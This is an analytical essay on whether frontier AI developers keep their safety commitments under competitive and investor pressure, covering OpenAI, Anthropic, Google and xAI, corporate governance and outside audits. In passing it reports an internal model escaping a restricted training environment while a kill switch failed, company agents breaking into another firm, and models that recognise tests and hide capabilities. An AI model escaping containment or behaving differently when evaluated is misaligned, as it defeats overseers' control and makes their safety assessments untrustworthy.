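A competitor clause in a safety policy lets a company change its safeguards in response to what rivals do. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own clause. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

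These conditions make the clause less permissive than it first sounds, but a company can satisfy the last one by being only slightly safer than the least careful developer. If every company had such a clause, one reckless release could lower standards across the industry, and each of the other companies could still truthfully say it was safer than the developer behind that release.

An earlier promise by OpenAI failed without any such clause. In July 2023 the company created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received close to that much and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike,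 left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI could have argued that it had three more years to deliver. The promise contained no schedule, and nobody outside could measure how much computing power the team was using. Inside the company, the tradeoff was easy to see, since chips used for long-term safety work could not train or run products.

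### Late reports and a missed deadline

Some companies fell short on promises that would have been easy to keep. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without the report on capabilities and risks that normally comes with a new model. Google described the release as experimental and published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British members of Parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

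OpenAI launched its deep research tool in early February 2025 and published the safety report more than three weeks later. When it released GPT-4.1 that April, it published none, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Omitting the report may have been consistent with its commitments, because the White House text covers only significant new models. The omission also shows how a company can benefit from deciding for itself which models its commitments cover.

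In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety policy and promised a revised version within three months. It missed the 10 May deadline without public explanation. It released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July and did not publish the finished policy until late August.

A report takes some staff time and might delay a launch by a few weeks. None of the three companies said that competition had forced it to be late. The rush to release models probably contributed, but so did the lack of serious consequences. Google faced critical press coverage and a letter, and xAI faced even less.

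### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic kept a much more expensive promise in its dispute with the Pentagon. It had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and in early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

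Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for businesses with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, taking the work Anthropic had refused.

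Anthropic kept its limits and challenged the Pentagon's designation in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

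The dispute shows that a company can keep a promise under severe pressure, even when a competitor steps in. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model. The limits were simple and the argument took place in public, so giving in would have been obvious. Many of Anthropic's staff and customers admired the refusal. By keeping the limits, the company lost a customer and exposed itself to government retaliation, but it did not have to slow its research.

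### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI came closer to testing a promise of that kind in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for an unreleased model called Astra. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

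OpenAI's framework required it to slow the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI has said that a Critical model needs safeguards even before release, because the model could attack something on its own initiative during training. The safeguards are also meant to prevent criminals from misusing the finished product.

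Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a broader pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

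Astra's rating was only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI had also not yet formally rated Astra as Critical, though it had by 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI had strong reasons to tighten security after its agents broke into another company, whatever it had promised, so it is hard to tell how much the framework itself achieved. But some of the restrictions were tied to the rating. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools once it decided on 7 August that the model might be Critical, and it gave the same reason for applying its strictest security rules to Astra.

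OpenAI wrote that the precautions involved "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring its models added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them. After a serious alert, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI's pause also came at a bad time commercially. 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that investors were already disappointed by how slowly OpenAI's revenue was growing compared with Anthropic's. Chief executive Sam Altman said a new model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases. Some commentators suspected the pause was a marketing exercise or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders had little way to check.

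The delay was short, and by November OpenAI had introduced an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Before that, on 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering, and the kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This second pause suggests that the changes made in August were not enough, and that OpenAI was willing to stop more than once.

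Anthropic then paused too. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause, and under its current policy it would "strongly consider" pausing even where its commitments do not require it.

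Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. A pause in general releases is narrower than the old promise, which also covered training, and Anthropic can end such a pause whenever it chooses.

These pauses complicate Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0. He wrote in February that he did not believe a policy like this would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI did slow down within six months, partly because of its framework. Karnofsky could reply that two weeks is not significant, or that an actual attack did more than the policy to cause the slowdown.

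### Why some promises survived

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders see a breach? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Possibly years of delay | Partly | Withdrawn before it applied |
| OpenAI: computing power for superalignment | A fifth of what it had secured by mid-2023 | No | Reportedly never delivered |
| Google: publish safety reports for new models | Some staff time or a short delay | Yes | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
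| xAI: finish its policy within three months | Very little | Yes | More than three months late |
| Anthropic: limits on military use | A large contract and government retaliation | Yes | Kept |
| OpenAI: safeguards while developing a Critical model | Weeks of training and extra computing power | Partly | Kept, as far as outsiders can tell |

The consequences of breaking a promise seem to explain these outcomes better than how hard it was to keep or how visible a breach would be. Companies missed some of the easiest promises, and Anthropic kept one of the hardest. Anyone could see that Google's report was missing, but hardly anyone switched to a different chatbot because a safety report was three weeks late. Anthropic would have damaged its reputation with its own staff and customers if it had given in to the Pentagon. OpenAI had just suffered a public security failure and could expect a much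 worse response to another.

It also matters whether a company knows how to keep its promise. OpenAI could build better isolation and monitoring in weeks, whereas Anthropic did not think it could protect its models from the most capable governments, so its old promise might have led to a pause with no clear end.

Anthropic changed its promise because it expected to lose to competitors if it kept the promise, much as the race models predict when a company can rewrite its own promise. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Without rivals, a long pause would still have been expensive, but Anthropic could not have argued that pausing made the world less safe.

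But competition does not explain everything Anthropic left out. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have given rivals much of an advantage. Anthropic kept its flexibility on these points too, which suggests that it disliked binding itself even when doing so posed little competitive risk.

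Competition is an even weaker excuse for the missing reports, since a company can write one while its rivals do the same. OpenAI's clause is harder to judge. The company did not cite it in either of its August statements, although it was under heavy commercial pressure and could have looked for a rival with weaker safeguards. Instead it slowed down, but only briefly and after an embarrassing failure. No frontier developer is yet known to have held back so long that a rival overtook it as a result.

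## Whether investors push companies away from their commitments

Investors have more direct power over a company than its rivals do, because they may be able to vote out its directors or refuse to pay for its next data centre. Hermle and Leicht expected investors to use that power against any commitment that conflicted with profit.

Financial pressure could weaken a company's commitments in at least six ways. In the table, "documented" means there is evidence of the pressure from a contract, a filing or the people involved, and "inferred" means there is evidence only of a motive.

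| Channel | How it could weaken a promise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Investors replace directors who delay a release | Inferred, since outside investors do not control the board of OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Conditions on funding | Investors withhold money until the company changes | Documented at OpenAI, but over its legal structure, not a safeguard |
| The next funding round | The company avoids delays that would put off new investors | Inferred |
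| Spending already contracted | The company needs new products to pay its bills | The bills are documented, their effect on safety is inferred |
| Staff who hold shares | Employees lose money if caution lowers the company's value | Staff pressure is documented, but its link to shares only partly |
| Duties of a listed company | Directors fear lawsuits and a falling share price | Inferred, since Anthropic listed only in November 2026 |

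### The week OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business. Investors had no say in who sat on the board, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, found out only minutes before the public did.

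People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over safety. According to Fortune (2026), safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said he had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. But WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

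Investors began pressing for Altman's return within a day or so, and Reuters reported that some were considering a lawsuit. They had no votes, so they could not force the board to act. Microsoft had more leverage because OpenAI ran on its computers. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and the company made it known that OpenAI's staff could follow.

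Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. If they had left, the non-profit would have controlled a company with almost no staff. The board agreed on 21 November to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

The employees' threat therefore did more than the investors' lobbying to reverse the decision, but Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many employees were loyal to Altman and angry that the board would not explain itself, and nobody has established how much the share sale influenced them.

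OpenAI's use of shares to keep former staff quiet is better documented. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company had told departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms. Until then, the people best placed to expose a broken promise could have lost a lot of money by doing so.

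### The money behind OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's investors found it easier to get what they wanted when they attached conditions to new money. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

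The investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. OpenAI first planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both officials let a revised version go ahead that October. The business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of it, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

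The attorneys general obtained several safety conditions in return:

- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require safeguards, and can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may attend the business's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
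- The foundation appoints the directors of the business, and OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making major changes to this arrangement.

SoftBank's condition put documented financial pressure on a frontier developer, and it worked. However, it concerned the investors' rights and returns, and no published term required OpenAI to weaken a safeguard or release a model sooner. The new rule on safety decisions is stricter than the law for an ordinary public benefit corporation. The main doubt is whether anyone will use these powers against the business. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except the committee's chair also sat on the board of the business.

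### Anthropic's public benefit duty and its trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

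The duty to balance these against profit legally protects directors who put safety first, but rarely forces them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a company for failing to strike the balance, and a court will normally accept any informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors answerable to the public or give them a reason to act in its interest.

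Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill this gap. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. In October 2026 the four sitting trustees were Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

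The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. The table shows who holds the other votes, based on the filing and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Holder and share class | Votes on general matters | Directors it can elect | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% | Three of seven | None from this share |
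| Public and other ordinary shareholders, Class A | 49.9% | None if the founders vote together | Yes |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners, Class N | None, unless the law requires it | None | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, one Class T share | None | Four of seven | None |
| Employees other than the founders, Class E | Limited matters only | None | None from these shares |

The founders' share loses its power if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

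The trust has to use its power indirectly, by appointing directors who will act and replacing them if they do not. Its share does not let it veto a model's release or vote on a merger or other general business. The directors it appoints still owe a duty to shareholders as well as to the public.

The trust has also been slow to use its main power, choosing directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

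Shareholders can also change the trust itself. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the trust as outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes their explanation that a supermajority of shareholders can amend the trust and its powers, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic had not said how large that majority must be, so the essay raises the concern that investors might be able to overrule the trust whenever it mattered.

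The company's charter offers more protection than that suggests. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version, points out that the trust keeps its shares until it agrees to convert them. Anthropic also had to give the trust five days' notice before a sale of shares carrying half the votes. Loops found no clause in the 2026 charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the override mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

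After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The listing therefore made the trust safer from outside investors but left it vulnerable to the people it is supposed to supervise. The founders and staff may care more about safety than an investment fund would, but they also own a lot of stock. Each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

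### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares. The cost of those notes on Anthropic's books rose with the company's value.

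Anthropic's future bills are a more serious burden. It has committed to spending about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases in the October filing. About $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

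If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over those twelve months, slightly less than it has promised to spend. It could still afford to delay a model. Mowshowitz puts its money on hand before the listing at $131 billion, and the share sale brought in about $117 billion more after fees. Together they would cover more than three years of bills at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue. But $900 billion is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter level, so Anthropic can pay it only if it grows quickly or keeps raising money, and a long pause would make both harder.

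The contracts also give suppliers leverage over Anthropic. Some set conditions for drawing on a supplier's financing or specify what happens if Anthropic does not pay rent. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used these rights to pressure Anthropic, so the effect on its safety promises is an inference from the size of its bills.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz sums up one passage as an admission that the company does not fully maximise profits. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to people other than investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound as normal as possible, and played down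 both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It also indicated that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own, although it would let in outside evaluators. A company that has sold shares on this basis may find it harder to justify a long pause in AI research, where Anthropic expects some of the gravest dangers, according to its own policy.

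### The November share sale and the duties that came with it

The sale went ahead. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, called it the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic (2026) announced the final terms the next day:

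| | Public offering | Private sale |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Public investors | AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners |
| Shares | 1.127 billion Class A | 313 million Class N |
| Price per share | $83 | $83 |
| Amount raised before fees | $93.5 billion, including about $2 billion for existing shareholders | $26.0 billion |
| Votes | One per share, but 49.9% at most in total | None, unless the law requires it |

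Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning to public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders wanted the extra votes partly to protect themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The strong demand for the shares suggests that a company growing fast enough can raise enormous sums without giving investors control. This counts against Hermle and Leicht's argument, at least while the market is enthusiastic.

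Before the listing, investors with preferred shares chose one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders now control the vote for that seat. After the sale, Amazon owned about 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 percent, but neither stake carries a vote on who runs the company.

Shareholders who cannot vote directors out can still sell their shares. If sales push the price down, raising money becomes more expensive and staff who hold shares earn less. In 2021, for example, Unilever's subsidiary Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board Unilever could not easily remove, decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements. Several US states then took almost $1 billion of pension money out of Unilever, according to a Fortune article comparing Ben & Jerry's with AI companies. Those states were acting to make a political point rather than to raise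 profits.

Shareholders can also sue. If a listed company hides bad news and its share price then falls, investors often claim that it misled them. The risk of such a suit could discourage a company from pausing suddenly, but also from making false claims about safety. Delaware's rules on public benefit corporations may help too, because they let shareholders sue over the balance between profit and purpose. Shareholders of a private company need 2 percent of its shares to do this, which would be about $30 billion worth at Anthropic's offer price, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. A group that thought Anthropic was neglecting its mission could now sue with a much smaller stake, although it would probably struggle to win.

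Anthropic has been public for too short a time to show how much these duties matter. Being listed did not prevent it from pausing general releases of advanced models on 30 November, ten days after the sale closed. But the company already had investors' money by then, and a pause announced before the sale might have cost it tens of billions of dollars.

Anthropic's behaviour before the listing is also hard to interpret. The evaluators at METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A company might well speed up to impress investors, but METR thought much of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research, an advantage Anthropic would have had even without a listing.

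### OpenAI's delayed listing

In an interview Fortune published on 12 September 2026, the day several chief executives endorsed slower AI development, Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. He called it an "ill-advised moment" and pointed to the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Altman thought OpenAI could do that work better as a private company.

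Altman's reasoning is some evidence that public shareholders would add pressure, since the head of a frontier developer expected them to get in the way. It is also evidence that existing investors could not insist on a quick listing, or did not want to, even though one would have made it easier for many of them to sell their shares.

OpenAI had other reasons to wait, though. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. It also did not urgently need the money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised $122 billion privately at an $852 billion valuation, in a round announced that March. A delay until 2027 was therefore much easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company running out of cash.

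Safety statements can also help a company sell shares. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, analysts and former officials said the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour while they needed fresh capital. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both replies are true, but neither rules out the financial motive. If investors do like a cautious reputation, it matters more whether they will also pay for the company to act cautiously.

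### Whether money can reward safety

Investors have not punished Anthropic for its reputation for safety. When Anthropic (2025) announced a funding round at a $183 billion valuation in September 2025, Divesh Makan of ICONIQ, the lead investor, said the investment reflected "our belief in their values", though investors rarely criticize a company's values in its own press release. By late May 2026 the company was worth $965 billion, even though it had since defied the Pentagon. But it had also dropped its promise to pause during that period, and its revenue had grown very quickly. That growth is probably enough to explain the higher valuation.

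Shareholder proposals are a more direct test because investors have to say what they want when they vote. In February 2024, about 37.5 percent of votes at Apple supported a proposal by the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. In December 2023, about 21 percent of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal about AI and misinformation. Both proposals failed, and neither involved anything like a limit on dangerous models. A proposal for such a limit would have even less chance at Anthropic, where the founders' one share can outvote everyone else's.

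Insurers could do more, because they can charge careless customers extra, as the nuclear industry's insurers do. So far many have preferred not to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* reported that three large insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI claims. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because they could not buy enough cover.

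An exclusion gives a company some incentive to be careful by making it bear more of its own losses, but the exclusion applies equally to careful and reckless developers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, is trying an approach closer to the nuclear model by auditing AI agents against a safety standard before insuring them. Its insurance is mostly for businesses worried about an agent's mistakes, such as leaking data. No insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so premiums cannot reflect the dangers that frontier safety policies mainly address.

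Large customers mostly ask for contract terms that protect themselves, commonly on privacy, reliability and copyright claims. The European Commission has supported model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, covering matters such as risk management and record-keeping for the system being bought. A buyer using such clauses would learn little about whether the developer could prevent the theft of its most dangerous model.

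Customers' wishes can even conflict with safety. Businesses generally want a supplier to keep as little of their data as possible, but a developer needs records to spot someone spreading a dangerous project over many conversations. Mowshowitz mentions problems over data retention with Anthropic's Fable model while explaining the company's weak third quarter. The Pentagon, the most powerful customer so far to take a position on a developer's limits, demanded fewer limits.

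### Companies with a rich parent or a controlling founder

Google DeepMind does not have to raise money from outside investors because Google's parent, Alphabet, funds it from advertising profits. If fundraising were the main threat to safety commitments, Google DeepMind should keep its commitments better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its record gives little sign of that. For example, it published the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

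A parent company can also overrule a laboratory more easily than a group of investors can. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly accepted a ban on military uses of the technology and agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for more independence, but Google ended the talks without granting it, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Alphabet's outside shareholders could not have forced that change, because founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes.

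Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes let him ignore Meta's other shareholders, but the company still refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Elon Musk controlled xAI when it missed its own deadline for a safety policy. Protection from investors lets the people in charge do what they want, so it helps safety only if they want to be careful. Anthropic's founders now have much the same freedom as Zuckerberg, with a trust to check them.

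Google and Microsoft are a more complicated case because each has invested in a company it competes with. Google's 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic was worth about $200 billion at the offer price, and Google would share in the profits if Claude beat Gemini. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company that minds a rival's success less has less reason to cut precautions. Microsoft now owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it loses less than either company would if the other got ahead.

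## Whether outsiders can tell if a commitment is being kept

Investors cannot react to a broken commitment they do not know about, and outsiders cannot easily see how well a company guards its model weights or how generously it interprets an ambiguous test result. Researchers have tried to find out by reading what companies publish and, more recently, by working inside the companies' offices.

### Scores based on what companies publish

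Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Each of their thirty indicators quotes a phrase from the commitments. They split the promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, into three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. A company earned a point for each indicator that its publications showed it had met.

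OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Early signatories tended to score higher than later ones. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which all signed in July 2023 and scored at least 60 percent. The other ten companies must therefore have averaged less than 48 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, had the lowest score. This is only weak evidence that signing early made a company more careful, because the six leaders build their own frontier models and the commitments fit them better. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to secure model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

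Wang and colleagues give a company zero if it publishes nothing about how it guards its weights, even if it guards them very well. They acknowledge that this is a problem, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it catches insiders. The 17 percent average therefore shows that the public cannot confirm that companies protect their weights, but companies may still be protecting them.

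The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so *Fortune*'s report that OpenAI had deprived its superalignment team of computing power could not have lowered OpenAI's score. Because the study measures disclosure as well as conduct, a company can raise its score just by writing more about what it already does. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it and explain what they did because of it.

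The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index depends more on expert judgement. A panel of outside specialists reviews the evidence on each company, including any answers to the institute's questionnaire, and gives letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, with Anthropic narrowly ahead, and Meta got a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than today's. The institute published a newer edition in summer 2026.

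The index and the White House study disagree about which company leads, and even more about Meta, which is among the top six in one and near the bottom in the other. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measure. Wang and colleagues gave credit for watermarking tools and for research on problems such as cancer, and they checked only whether a company had done something, not how well. The institute's panel judged quality and put more weight on catastrophic risks. A company can therefore keep most of its White House commitments and still be badly prepared for the dangers that frontier safety policies cover.

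### Why thresholds are hard to check

People can disagree about what a capability threshold measures, even though a model either reaches it or does not, which ought to make it easier to check than a promise to empower a safety team. Anthropic's AI research threshold, for example, depends partly on how much AI speeds up progress, which can be measured in several ways.

Anthropic once reported a survey in which staff said its Mythos model made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher outside the company asked what that number meant. It could mean that Anthropic's models were as useful to the company as having its technical staff do all their work four times as fast without AI, which the researcher thought very unlikely. Or staff might only have been finishing certain tasks four times as fast.

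Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the speed-up from a different public figure. Anthropic had said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if the calculation is right, researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily improve their models twice as fast, because they may still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

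Companies also run out of useful tests. Once a model can do nearly everything in a test, the test is saturated and cannot show how much more capable the next model is. By August 2026, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that this made Anthropic less confident in its own risk assessment.

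A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than usual, or hides what it can do, a reassuring result is poor evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August risk report and accepts that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

When tests stop working, a company has to rely more on its own judgement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

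Outside readers could not have settled the matter themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the February report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic only summarised, including its internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Sometimes even the company does not know that a safeguard has failed. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to Ai.rud.is. It then raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with publishing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. But Mowshowitz's approval depends on presuming that Anthropic has not silently left out something worse, which readers of the report cannot check.

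### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got a much closer look when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on staffing, computing power and AI use. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, and forecasts for a future model.

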